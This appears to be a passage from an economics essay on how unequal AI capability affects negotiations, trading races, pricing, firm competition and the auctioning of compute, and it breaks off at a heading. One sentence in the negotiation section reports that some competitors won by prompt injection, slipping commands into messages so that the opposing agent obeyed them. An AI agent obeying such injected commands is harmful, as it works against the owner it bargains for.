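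If buyer and seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel, leaving the price 23 cents higher. This resembles the contest model, where equal price cuts left the odds unchanged.

The extra deals created value if a better agent found trades that would not otherwise have happened, but not if it beat a colleague's agent to them. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, closed 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199, and two of those included Haiku agents. These counts give no sign that stronger agents increased total trade.

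People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Unlike a litigant who loses a case, a shopper who pays $2 too much may never find out, and so has no reason to pay for a better agent or complain about the one they have.

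Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been due to chance.

The study was limited to volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and the agents all came from one maker, which also sells the stronger model. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at spotting good opportunities, because the completed trades were not randomly assigned. The price gap might grow if companies tuned their agents to extract money from strangers, or shrink if buyers could compare many sellers of the same product.

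Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through agents. Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. But the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents needed better information about what people wanted to read to create more value, and free users can supply that as well as paying ones.

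### What the weaker side keeps

Studies of negotiation over invented goods can measure the total gain from a trade and how the two sides split it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which the buyer knew how well the product would sell and the seller didn't. Some paired GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, with the smaller GPT-5-mini. All of these unequal pairs reached a deal, and they captured as much of the possible gain as equal pairs did. The table shows the buyer's share of that gain.

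| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The weaker side still gained from trading. A buyer using GPT-5-mini kept 35% of the gain against the stronger model, and a seller using it kept 48%. Under Tullock's formula, a side that makes almost no effort gets almost nothing. But a bargainer can always refuse a bad offer, and the other side loses its own gain if the deal falls through.

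Using a weaker agent hurt sellers more than buyers. Against a GPT-5.2 opponent, upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised a buyer's share by less than 3 points and a seller's by 14. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found the same pattern with older models negotiating over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with those using a strong agent, buyers with a weak agent paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with a weak agent accepted prices 9.5% lower on average.

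A 9.5% price reduction is large for a seller. If a product costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, accepting $90.50 cuts the profit from $20 to $10.50. A small shop that sells through a weak agent to customers with strong ones could lose nearly half its profit. The usual worry is about consumers facing large merchants. A 2% markup on groceries is a nuisance for a consumer, but the same markup on a $400,000 house is $8,000.

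The weaker side does not always gain, because some cheap models accept deals they should refuse. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the least capable group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. Nearly all of these errors came from two older models that don't reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues found that one small model exceeded its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases. Liang and Xu recommend using a separate program to check every contract for a loss before signing. The check is simple arithmetic and costs almost nothing.

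The free models of late 2026 are probably past this danger, but they may still get worse prices from suppliers than the best models do. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated online business, every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the honest negotiations it concluded. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of each bargaining range, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, kept 60%. If a supplier could go $10 lower on each unit, Claude would save about $8 per unit and Kimi $6.

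A richer user can also get a worse deal. Zhu and colleagues gave the same buying agents different budgets for the same products. Agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the list price. The gap between the best and worst discounts was almost 9 percentage points. A user can avoid this by giving the agent a lower spending limit.

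A buyer with an agent can still know less than the seller, as when a mechanic knows whether a car needs a new part and the customer doesn't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such markets with AI agents on both sides. When the same agents traded for 16 rounds, the two sides' combined gains rose, but buyers ended up worse off. Sellers cheated less when buyers could recognize them from one round to the next.

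The results favor Zuckerberg more if the question is whether people do better than they do today. Few people can afford a professional to haggle over a car or a phone contract, and *PieArena* (2026) reports that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students on business-school negotiation cases. A buyer with an agent like that may do better than a buyer alone, even against a dealer with a stronger agent. But none of these experiments compares the result when both sides have agents with what the same buyer would have paid before either side had one.

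### Cheap ways to bargain better

Instructions mattered a great deal in some experiments, even if the model mattered most in Anthropic's. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a competition, first reported in 2025, in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for bargaining agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall. Aggressive ones sometimes got excellent terms, but ended without a deal more often than warm ones did. Some participants succeeded by prompt injection, which means slipping commands into a message so that the opponent's agent obeys them. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions.

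These findings contradict Anthropic's less than they seem to. In Project Deal, Anthropic mostly varied the model and the agent's manner, and a colleague whose agent talked like a weary cowboy did fine. Instructions that change an agent's limits can affect the result. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal got more money because they asked for more.

Patience is one such limit. In Liang and Xu's mixed pairs, buyers got about 67% of the gain when their agent valued the future highly and the seller's didn't, and about 26% when the roles were reversed. That is a difference of about 41 points, compared with about 17 for the choice of model. Anyone can instruct an agent to be patient, but its owner still bears the cost of any delay, and a small supplier that must meet its payroll on Friday can't wait as long as a supermarket chain can. In such cases the richer side's advantage comes from its cash reserves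 and would remain even if both sides had identical AI.

When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason more before each offer, negotiations ended sooner, but each side's share stayed the same. For a simple contract, a bargainer with a strong model may therefore soon stop gaining from extra reasoning. Liang and Xu also found that when the models come from different companies, the most capable one doesn't always win. Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller against flagships from OpenAI and Google.

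Special-purpose software can also beat general models. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and truckers negotiate prices and a matching program pairs them. Nine language models, all small enough to run on one workstation, lost significantly to the two best purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One large reasoning model found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its answers kept timing out. The study didn't test the strongest paid models, and some of the researchers work for a freight technology company.

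In the trucking market, competition also limited what a hard bargainer could gain. One bargaining program beat all eight of its rivals when truckers were scarce. When shippers became scarce instead, its chance of finding a customer fell from 62% to 16%, because shippers went to truckers who asked for less. Someone with a mediocre agent and three competing offers may get a better price than someone with an excellent agent and one offer.

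### The race for speed in trading

Financial markets offer decades of evidence on what happens when everyone can buy an advantage and some buy more of it. For a fee, stock exchanges let any trading firm place its computers next to the exchange's own and receive faster data. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, explains why firms want this speed and who ends up paying for it.

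Most exchanges keep a list of standing offers to buy and sell, and handle new messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Some firms make money by always offering both to buy a share at, say, $99.99 and to sell it at $100.01, keeping the difference. If news suddenly makes the share worth $100.05, the firm must cancel its offer to sell 100 shares at $100.01 before somebody takes it.

If ten firms react equally fast to news that makes one firm's offer too low, that firm sends a message to cancel it and the other nine send messages to buy. The first message to arrive wins, so the firm loses $4 to a rival nine times in ten, an expected loss of $3.60 each time such news arrives. If it sells 1,000 shares to ordinary investors in between, it must charge them about a third of a cent more per share to break even.

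This problem arises even when all ten firms are equally fast, and each then has a reason to become slightly faster than the rest. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a new cable between Chicago and New York, which cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Budish and colleagues studied two investments that track the same index, one traded in each city. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a price gap between them fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. Firms had to be faster to profit from a gap, but the profit available from each one stayed about the same.

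In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured how much trading races cost other investors. Ordinary market data show only who won a race, so they used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include failed attempts. They found about one race a minute in each of the largest shares, with the typical race lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about 0.005% of the amount they traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets, the sums at stake come to about $5 billion a year.

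Fifty cents is a small amount for an individual, and other research finds benefits from automated trading. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found that it narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for shares in large American companies. Budish and colleagues object to the race for speed, which makes trading more expensive than it needs to be.

"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry out all the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. A firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, about 1% of the time.

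Batching also makes firms compete on price rather than speed. When nine firms all see an offer at $100.01 for a share worth $100.05, they must outbid one another. The price rises to about $100.05, and the firm that made the offer loses almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating races to trade first would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

Batch auctions would make investors wait up to a tenth of a second longer, which hardly matters to a pension fund. The greater obstacle is that exchanges earn money from selling speed. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim later argued that this leaves an exchange little reason to adopt batch auctions on its own.

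Language models are far too slow for races measured in millionths of a second, but speed also matters in slower contests where the first response wins. If one trader's agent takes two seconds to understand a company's earnings report and another's takes ten, the price may have moved before the second trader can act. AI companies already charge more for faster answers, so free access to the same model would not put the two traders on equal terms.

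### When pricing software is unequal

Shops also compete on how fast they change their prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay examined hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change prices every hour, while others did so once a day or once a week. The faster ones responded quickly when a slower rival changed its price, and tended to charge less for the same medicine.

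Brown and MacKay found that when some shops can change prices faster than others, prices can rise at every shop, even without any agreement among them. A slow shop gains little by cutting its price, because the fast shop will respond at once and win back much of the business. The slow shop does better to set a high price, which lets the fast shop charge more too.

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which cost them $10 a pair. If a shop raises its price by $1, it loses three sales a day, two of them to the other shop. When both charge $20, each sells 30 pairs a day and makes a $300 profit, and neither can earn more by changing its price while the other's stays the same. Now suppose one shop sets its price for a week while the other can respond immediately.

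| | Price | Sales a day | Profit a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $20.00 each | 30 each | $300 each |
| Slow shop, facing a fast rival | $21.43 | 26.7 | $305 |
| Fast shop | $20.48 | 31.4 | $329 |

The average buyer pays $20.91, almost 5% more, which is close to Brown and MacKay's estimate that algorithmic pricing raised the prices of the allergy medicines by roughly 5%.

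In this example even the disadvantaged shop gains. If it got the same software for free and both shops went back to setting prices at the same time, its profit would fall from $305 to $300. The slow shop therefore prefers to stay slow, so universal access wouldn't lead to equal use. Shoppers lose, although they took no part in the contest between the shops.

Giving everyone fast software may not protect shoppers either. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German gas stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only when both appeared to use the software. If each station's program responds to the other's price in seconds, a price cut wins no customers, so neither station has a reason to cut.

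Buyers' own AI could offset these increases. In an invented example, shopping agents make customers quicker to switch, so a shop that raises its price by $1 loses six sales, five of them to its rival. If the two shops set prices at the same time, the agents lower the price from $20 to $15.71. If one shop reprices faster than the other, the slower shop charges $17.23 and the faster one $16.35, both still well below $20. Shoppers in this example gain more from having agents than they lose from the shops' unequal software.

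How much shopping agents help customers depends on how the agents work. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models an assistant that knows what each customer wants and recommends the two best products. A maker of medium-quality goods may then stop trying to attract customers who would buy only at a low price, because it would have to give its other customers the same discount. Prices can rise even though the assistant ranks everything correctly and customers have more products to choose from.

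Agents may also search too little. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models. The agents missed the lowest price per unit more often when the instructions were vague and checking product details carried an artificial cost. Free users near a usage limit face a similar constraint, since each extra page the agent reads uses up some of their remaining allowance, but they can partly make up for it by asking explicitly for the lowest price per unit.

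### Small firms and large ones

Zuckerberg's claim about widespread prosperity depends partly on whether AI helps small firms catch up with large ones. So far, large firms use it much more. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 17% of European firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more. A year earlier, the figures were 11% and 41%. Small firms' use grew faster in relative terms, but the gap widened from 30 to 38 percentage points.

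Results also depend on how well a firm uses AI. *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), by Hyunjin Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 515 startups. Those that learned how other companies had reorganized their work around AI found 44% more uses for it and went on to earn about 1.9 times the revenue of the others. This is encouraging for small firms, since an example of good practice costs much less than a large token budget. An earlier trial by Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average it made no difference, because owners who had been doing well gained roughly 15% and those who had been doing badly lost roughly 8%. Both groups had the same adviser, but the weaker owners tended to ask it about harder problems.

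Large firms can also use AI to negotiate contracts that were previously too small to justify a buyer's time. Liang and Xu note that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If a human buyer's time costs $500 per negotiation, haggling to save $300 isn't worthwhile, and the supplier keeps its price. With an agent that costs $5, it is worthwhile. The supplier can use its own agent, but it has only one contract with Walmart, while Walmart can use thousands of negotiations to improve its agent. Some of these negotiations may still help both sides, for example by trading a lower price for faster payment.

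By lowering costs, AI makes small inventions worth developing, just as it made a dental practice worth attacking. Suppose a two-person company expects an app to earn $20,000. It won't build the app for $50,000, but it will if AI reduces the cost to $5,000. The company doesn't need as much AI as its largest competitors to build it.

Most of the benefit of such products goes to the people who use them. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. If an app is worth $1 million to its users and earns $20,000 in profit, it matters little to everyone else how two unequal firms split that profit. This is the strongest argument for expecting broad access to do good even when capacity is very unequal.

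However, evidence from before today's AI models suggests that large firms may do most of the inventing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured American companies' investment in AI by counting the AI specialists they employed. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly because they created more products. The growth went mostly to larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Small firms may do better this time, because a $20 subscription now does part of the work of specialists who were expensive to hire.

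Rivalry can still reduce the number of inventions. Suppose a large company uses its extra AI capacity to copy the app within a week and takes three quarters of the $20,000 in sales. The small company earns $5,000, just enough to cover its costs. If it expects to be copied even faster, it won't build the app, and users lose $1 million of value. The loss could be smaller if the large company would have thought of the idea itself, and copying can also help users because competition usually lowers prices. The small company therefore needs enough time or loyal customers to recover its costs. Cheaper AI lowers those costs but also lets rivals copy the app sooner.

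## Selling compute by auction

How much AI each side in a contest can buy depends on how AI companies sell it. In its essay, Meta promises that an auction will give everyone "the lowest price possible" for extra compute and direct capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

Zuckerberg had raised the idea with investors twelve days earlier, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). He said he expects more of Meta's AI products to work like its advertising, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results", and that over time this would let Meta "run an efficient auction over our compute". Meta's ad auction ranks ads by a score that combines the bid with Meta's own estimates of the ad's quality and of how likely the viewer is to respond, so the highest bid doesn't always win.

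The essay doesn't give the auction's rules, and Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), mentions subscription plans but no auction. The two promises therefore have to be judged by what auctions in general can do.

### Three auction formats

Suppose a company has three units of compute to sell and four customers bid what each unit is worth to them. One customer, a law firm, wants two units, and the others want one each. The table shows who wins and what they pay under three common auction formats.

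| Bidder | Bids | Units won | Uniform price | Pay-as-bid | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $100 and $80 | 2 | $120 | $180 | $80 |
| Game studio | $90 | 1 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| Biologist | $60 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Student | $20 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Seller receives | | | $180 | $270 | $140 |

In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price per unit, which here is the highest losing bid. In a pay-as-bid auction, winners pay what they offered. In a Vickrey auction, each winner pays the sum of the losing bids that would have won without it. Without the law firm, the biologist and the student would each have won a unit, so the firm pays their bids of $60 and $20.

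The table assumes that everyone bids honestly, but the format affects what people bid. Nobody would bid their full value in a pay-as-bid auction, because winning would then gain them nothing. Bidders try to guess the lowest bid that will win. If the law firm and the studio guess well, they bid just over $60 a unit and the seller gets about $180. If the firm bids only $55 for its second unit, the biologist may win that unit even though the firm values it more.

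In a uniform-price auction, a large buyer can gain by asking for less. If the law firm bids for only one unit, the biologist wins the third unit and the price falls to the student's $20. The firm then gains $80 from one unit instead of $60 from two, but a unit worth $80 to the firm goes to the biologist, who values it at $60. Economists call this demand reduction. Demand reduction hardly matters when millions of customers each buy a tiny share, so a uniform-price auction could work well for ordinary Muse users.

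Vickrey's format removes this temptation, because a bidder's own bids affect what it wins but not the price it pays. Honest bidding is the best choice whatever the others do, and the units go to the people who value them most, which economists call an efficient allocation. This holds if bidders know what a unit is worth to them, can afford to pay that much, and care only about the units they get. A litigant may be unable to pay that much, and also cares about how much the opponent gets.

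### Bidders with little money

The student's $20 bid may mean that the student has little use for the compute or has only $20. An auction treats both cases the same way. Daly therefore expects Meta's auction to favor employers over workers, because employers have far more capital.

Martin Weitzman's *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977) compares selling a fixed stock of a good at the price that clears the market with giving everyone an equal ration. Prices do better when people's needs differ widely and their incomes are similar, and rations do better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal.

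Rationing compute equally would waste a great deal of it, because one person wants a recipe and another wants to screen a million molecules. But tenants facing eviction need roughly the same AI help whatever their savings, and an auction would give more of it to those with more money.

Limited budgets also change which auction works best. Che and Gale's *Standard Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (1998) compares first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, with second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the highest losing bid. It finds that the first-price format raises more money and allocates the good better when bidders have spending limits.

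Suppose two people value a single unit at $100 and $60, and each has only $50. In a second-price auction, both bid $50 and a coin toss decides who gets it. In a first-price auction, the person who values it at $60 has a reason to bid less, perhaps $45, so the other can win by bidding $50. Vickrey's second-price format for a single unit, which is best in theory, can therefore do worse when bidders have too little money.

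Che, Gale and Ian Kim, in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (2013), found that giving a good away at random and letting people resell it can beat a competitive market. For example, suppose 200 people each want one of 100 units. Half of them would gain $400 from a unit and the other half $100. In each half, 50 people have plenty of money and 50 have only $50.

- In a market, the price settles between $50 and $100. All the people with money buy a unit and nobody else does, so the total gain is $25,000.
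- In a lottery with resale, 25 people in each of the four groups win a unit. The 25 poor winners who would gain $400 keep theirs. The 25 people with money who would gain $400 but lost the lottery buy units from winners who would gain only $100. The total gain is $32,500.

The highest possible total is $40,000. The best scheme that Che, Gale and Kim found sells the good below its market price to randomly chosen applicants and pays cash to people who don't apply, which discourages those who don't want it much from applying.

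Payment by results, which Zuckerberg wants for Meta's business products, could also help people who are short of money. A litigant without savings could promise part of the winnings, as some clients already do with lawyers. An auction that accepted these promises might even favor the side with the stronger case. If each side promises $10,000 for a win and one has a 70% chance of winning, its promise is worth $7,000 to the seller and the opponent's is worth $3,000. But this wouldn't help a tenant fighting an eviction, who wins no money to pay with.

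### Paying to keep compute from a rival

Ordinary auction theory assumes that losers don't care who wins. Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti dropped that assumption in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996). Suppose two hostile countries would each gain $10 million from owning a weapon and lose $100 million if the other got it. Each would then pay up to $110 million, mostly to keep the weapon from the other.

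The seller can earn even more by selling to nobody. It can ask each country for $100 million to keep the weapon off the market, and threaten to give the weapon to the other country if one refuses. Jehiel and colleagues proved that when the harm to losers is much larger than the value to the winner, a seller earns most by collecting payments and keeping the good. Ukraine struck a somewhat similar bargain in 1994, when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory in return for American aid, Russian reactor fuel and security assurances.

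A litigant has reason to buy extra compute both to improve their own case and to keep the opponent from using it.

### Two litigants and a researcher

Suppose an AI company auctions 20 units of compute. Two litigants are fighting over $100,000 in a Tullock lottery with r = 1, and a researcher would gain $2,000 from each unit.

As shown earlier, each of two equal litigants spends a quarter of the stake, or $25,000. At $2,500 a unit, each buys ten units, and together they use up the supply. The researcher, who would pay no more than $2,000 a unit, gets none. Each litigant has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if neither had bought any compute and the judge had tossed a coin. Together they have paid the seller $50,000, and society has lost research worth $40,000.

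The auction sold every unit of compute to the highest bidder, as intended, and the litigants bid no more than each unit was worth to them. The tenth unit raises a litigant's chance of winning by about two and a half percentage points. But the other litigant loses those points, so the compute is worth nothing to the two of them together. Meta's promise obscures the difference between the compute's value to each litigant and its value to both by using the word "collectively".

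The $2,500 price assumes that each litigant treats the other's purchase as fixed. If a litigant with ten units gives one up to the researcher, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.4%. If the unit goes to the opponent instead, the chance falls to 45%, so the unit is worth $5,000 to the litigant, about half of it for keeping the unit away from the opponent. Depending on the auction's rules, the price could therefore rise well above $2,500. At $5,000 a unit, the litigants would together pay the seller the whole $100,000 they are fighting over.

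The next table changes two other assumptions. In its second and third rows, money matters less in court. In the last row, one litigant has only $4,000 to spend.

| Case | Price per unit | Litigants' units | Researcher's units | Research lost | Litigants' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, both have enough money | $2,500 | 10 and 10 | 0 | $40,000 | 50:50 |
| r = 0.5, both have enough money | $2,000 | 6.25 each | 7.5 | $25,000 | 50:50 |
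| r = 0.25, both have enough money | $2,000 | 3.1 each | 13.8 | $12,500 | 50:50 |
| r = 1, one has only $4,000 | $2,000 | 8 and 2 | 10 | $20,000 | 80:20 |

The evidence on lawsuits suggested that r is below one half when both sides have lawyers, so the two middle rows may be closer to real litigation than the first. The researcher gets nothing only if r is at least 0.8. It may well be that high in other contests, such as races between trading firms, where a small lead decides who wins.

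When one litigant is short of money, the researcher gets half the compute, but the poorer litigant wins only 20% of the time even if the two cases are equally strong. The auction can therefore produce a fair contest that crowds out research or an unfair one that leaves room for it. If each litigant bought only two units, the contest would be fair and still leave room for research, but neither has a reason to stop at two.

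Two more assumptions affect the size of the loss. The example treats the litigants' compute as useless to anyone else. If it helps the judge reach the right verdict, the first row is worthwhile when the better verdict is worth more than $40,000 to the parties and the public. The example also counts only what the researcher would gain and pay for. If patients would benefit too, the loss is larger, because the researcher's bid doesn't include their benefits.

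Finally, the example fixes the supply at 20 units. If companies can build more at $2,000 a unit, they will do so until the price falls to that level, and the researcher can buy as many units as before. The litigants then buy 12.5 units each. The research is no longer lost, but society spends $50,000 on chips and electricity for the litigants, whose odds are still even.

### Whether the price would be the lowest possible

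A uniform-price auction gives everyone the lowest price possible for the quantity on sale, but the seller chooses that quantity. In the first example, three units are for sale, and at any price below $60 buyers would want at least four.

Suppose the company has a fourth unit. If it auctions all four, the highest losing bid is the student's $20, and the company takes in $80. If it keeps one back, it takes in $180. It could make even more by auctioning all four with a minimum price of $60, which would bring in $240. Holding back a unit or setting that minimum makes customers pay $60 per unit instead of $20. So the auction guarantees low prices only if the seller commits to offering all its capacity without a high minimum price, and Meta has made no such commitment.

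Its chief executive's other remarks suggest that it won't. "It would be foolish to basically just sell all of the compute", Zuckerberg said in July (Fortune 2026). He was arguing against renting out raw computing power for a quick profit, and expected a much higher margin from selling intelligence. He also told investors that outsiders were offering a significant premium over what Meta had paid for its compute. High margins are compatible with a price that balances supply and demand, but not with customers paying little more than the cost.

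Meta also uses compute itself, to train its models and run its advertising. When it decides how much to offer customers, it is in effect bidding against them, but it pays itself. A price that seems to come from an open auction may mostly reflect how much compute Meta decided to sell. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (2026), the law professor Ellen Goodman asks for companies to disclose how much compute they control, whom they allocate it to, including themselves, and on what terms they price it, which would help outsiders check.

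Competition could limit a seller's power, since customers can switch to another AI company. That works less well during a shortage, because companies that can sell all the compute they offer don't have to cut prices to attract customers. Zuckerberg said there was "just nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" in July, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*.

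Rivalry between customers also raises the seller's revenue. If the researcher were the only customer in the example, the 20 units would bring in at most $40,000. The litigants pay at least $50,000 for them. If the litigants were the only customers, they would pay $50,000 in total whether there were 10 units or 40, because equal rivals spend the same amount whatever the price. A company that sold only to litigants would therefore have no reason to build more compute, and could save money by building less without losing revenue.

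### Markets for compute so far

Amazon has the longest record of selling compute at prices that change with demand. From 2009, customers could bid for its spare capacity, sold as spot instances. Amazon published a spot price, and anyone who bid above it got a machine and kept it until the price rose past their bid. The system looked like a uniform-price auction, but Amazon didn't disclose how it set the price.

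In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2013), Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues used past prices to reconstruct how Amazon set them. They concluded that customers' bids usually didn't determine the price. Most of the time, Amazon probably drew it at random from a narrow range, using a hidden minimum that kept changing. In late 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and moved to smoother prices based on longer-term supply and demand. The case shows that customers can't tell from the prices alone whether an auction is real, but not that they paid too much, since spot machines were much cheaper than ordinary ones.

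AI companies sell priority more simply, by posting prices and letting customers choose how quickly they are served. As described earlier, OpenAI charges several times its standard rate for its fastest service and gives a discount for work that can wait. A litigant with a filing due tomorrow will pay for speed, while a researcher with a month to spare can take the discount. Priority pricing therefore sorts customers by urgency but not by the social value of their work, so an urgent motion to delay a trial can get the same priority as urgent research on a cure.

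A more ambitious plan is the compute exchange proposed by OneChronos, which builds trading exchanges, and Auctionomics, the company of the Nobel Prize-winning auction designer Paul Milgrom. Salmon (2025) wrote about it for Bloomberg in *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute*. At the time, the head of an AI company who wanted compute would call a supplier such as Amazon and ask for a price. Comparing offers was hard, which gave suppliers extra power over prices.

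The exchange would use combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on packages. One customer might need a hundred of the newest chips for an unbroken week. Another might accept older chips for more hours at a lower price, or let someone with an urgent job interrupt theirs. A computer would search for the combination of bids that makes the best use of every chip in every hour. Writing such bids by hand would be tedious, so AI agents would turn a customer's plain-English request into a detailed bid.

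Buyers could also resell compute they didn't need, which would make long contracts less risky. A futures market would let companies fix the price of next year's compute today. Salmon argues that investors won't put trillions of dollars into data centers without a way to insure against falling prices. As a precedent, Salmon points out that oil exploration attracted more money after crude oil futures began trading in the early 1980s. But Salmon concedes that the exchange could raise suppliers' profit margins if easier trading increases demand faster than supply.

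An exchange like this would mainly serve companies that buy compute in bulk. It could still help a tenant indirectly, if cheaper wholesale compute led to cheaper AI subscriptions. But package bidding does nothing about the problem of the two litigants, because Milgrom's methods find the allocation with the highest total bids, and the litigants would still outbid the researcher.

### What auctions do better

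Alternatives to an auction also have problems. If the company in the example sold its 20 units at a fixed price of $1,000 each, all three customers would want more than their share, and the company would have to choose among the customers. If it served whoever came first, one litigant could buy every unit for $20,000 and leave the opponent with nothing. In an auction, the opponent would have a chance to outbid the first litigant for some of the units.

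A company that doesn't auction its compute might favor its largest accounts, as Jasani said suppliers do when chips are scarce, or it might favor its friends. Bids are harder to manipulate than a sales manager's judgment, provided the company follows its published rules. Making customers wait in line wastes their time, but money paid in an auction goes to someone who can spend it on something useful.

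The seller could spend the auction revenue on free AI. Muse has no advertising, and Wang told Axios that the paid plans help cover the cost of compute. If the seller spent the litigants' $50,000 on more compute at $2,000 a unit, it could give away 25 units, more than the researcher lost. A rule that auction revenue must fund compute for free users would therefore do a lot to answer the fairness objection. Meta promises free versions in its essay but doesn't say how large they will be or tie them to the auction's revenue.

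Companies can also use prices to decide where to build. If customers in one region pay twice as much as those in another, a new data center should probably go in the first region. Prices are a less reliable guide when contests push them up. In the example, investors would infer from a price of $2,500 that another unit would create $2,500 of value, but its most valuable use is research worth $2,000.

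The case for auctioning compute is strongest for most uses of AI, because they don't harm anyone else. If a bakery outbids a game studio for compute, the bakery probably has the more valuable use for it, unless it just has more money. The case is weakest for contests between people of unequal wealth. An ordinary auction doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of use, and if an auction charged more for use in contests, customers would have a reason to hide that use.

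### Giving everyone a share

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a different starting point on the *All-In* podcast in 2024. He said the future might look less like universal basic income and more like "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the compute for a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, according to TechSpot. Altman didn't go into detail, and TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome compute in place of monthly cash.

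Unlike a slice, a free allowance fixed in tokens loses value when tokens get cheaper. If companies build ten times as much compute, each slice contains ten times as many tokens, so a poorer litigant's chance of winning doesn't shrink as prices fall, as long as total spending on compute stays the same.

Whether people can resell their slices matters a great deal in a contest. Suppose the two litigants and the researcher each get an equal share of the 20 units in the example, and one of the litigants has no spare money. In an auction, that litigant would have gotten no compute and, under Tullock's formula, would certainly have lost.

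- Without resale, each person uses about 6.7 units. The litigants' odds are even, and the research lost is worth about $26,700.
- With resale, the richer litigant buys almost five units from the researcher at about $2,000 each. The poorer litigant's chance falls to 37%, and the research lost rises to about $36,500, although the researcher is paid for it.

The poorer litigant wouldn't sell at that price, because one more unit would add about $3,500 to their expected winnings. The damage comes from other people's sales to the richer litigant, so a ban on selling to your own opponent would make little difference.

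Resale helps in Che, Gale and Kim's model because it moves units from people who barely want them to people who want them a lot. In the contest, it moves them to a litigant who uses them against someone else. Resale is therefore useful when people use compute for their own projects and harmful when they use it to fight each other. Allowing resale only for the first use would require someone to check what buyers did with the compute.

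### Allocation without money

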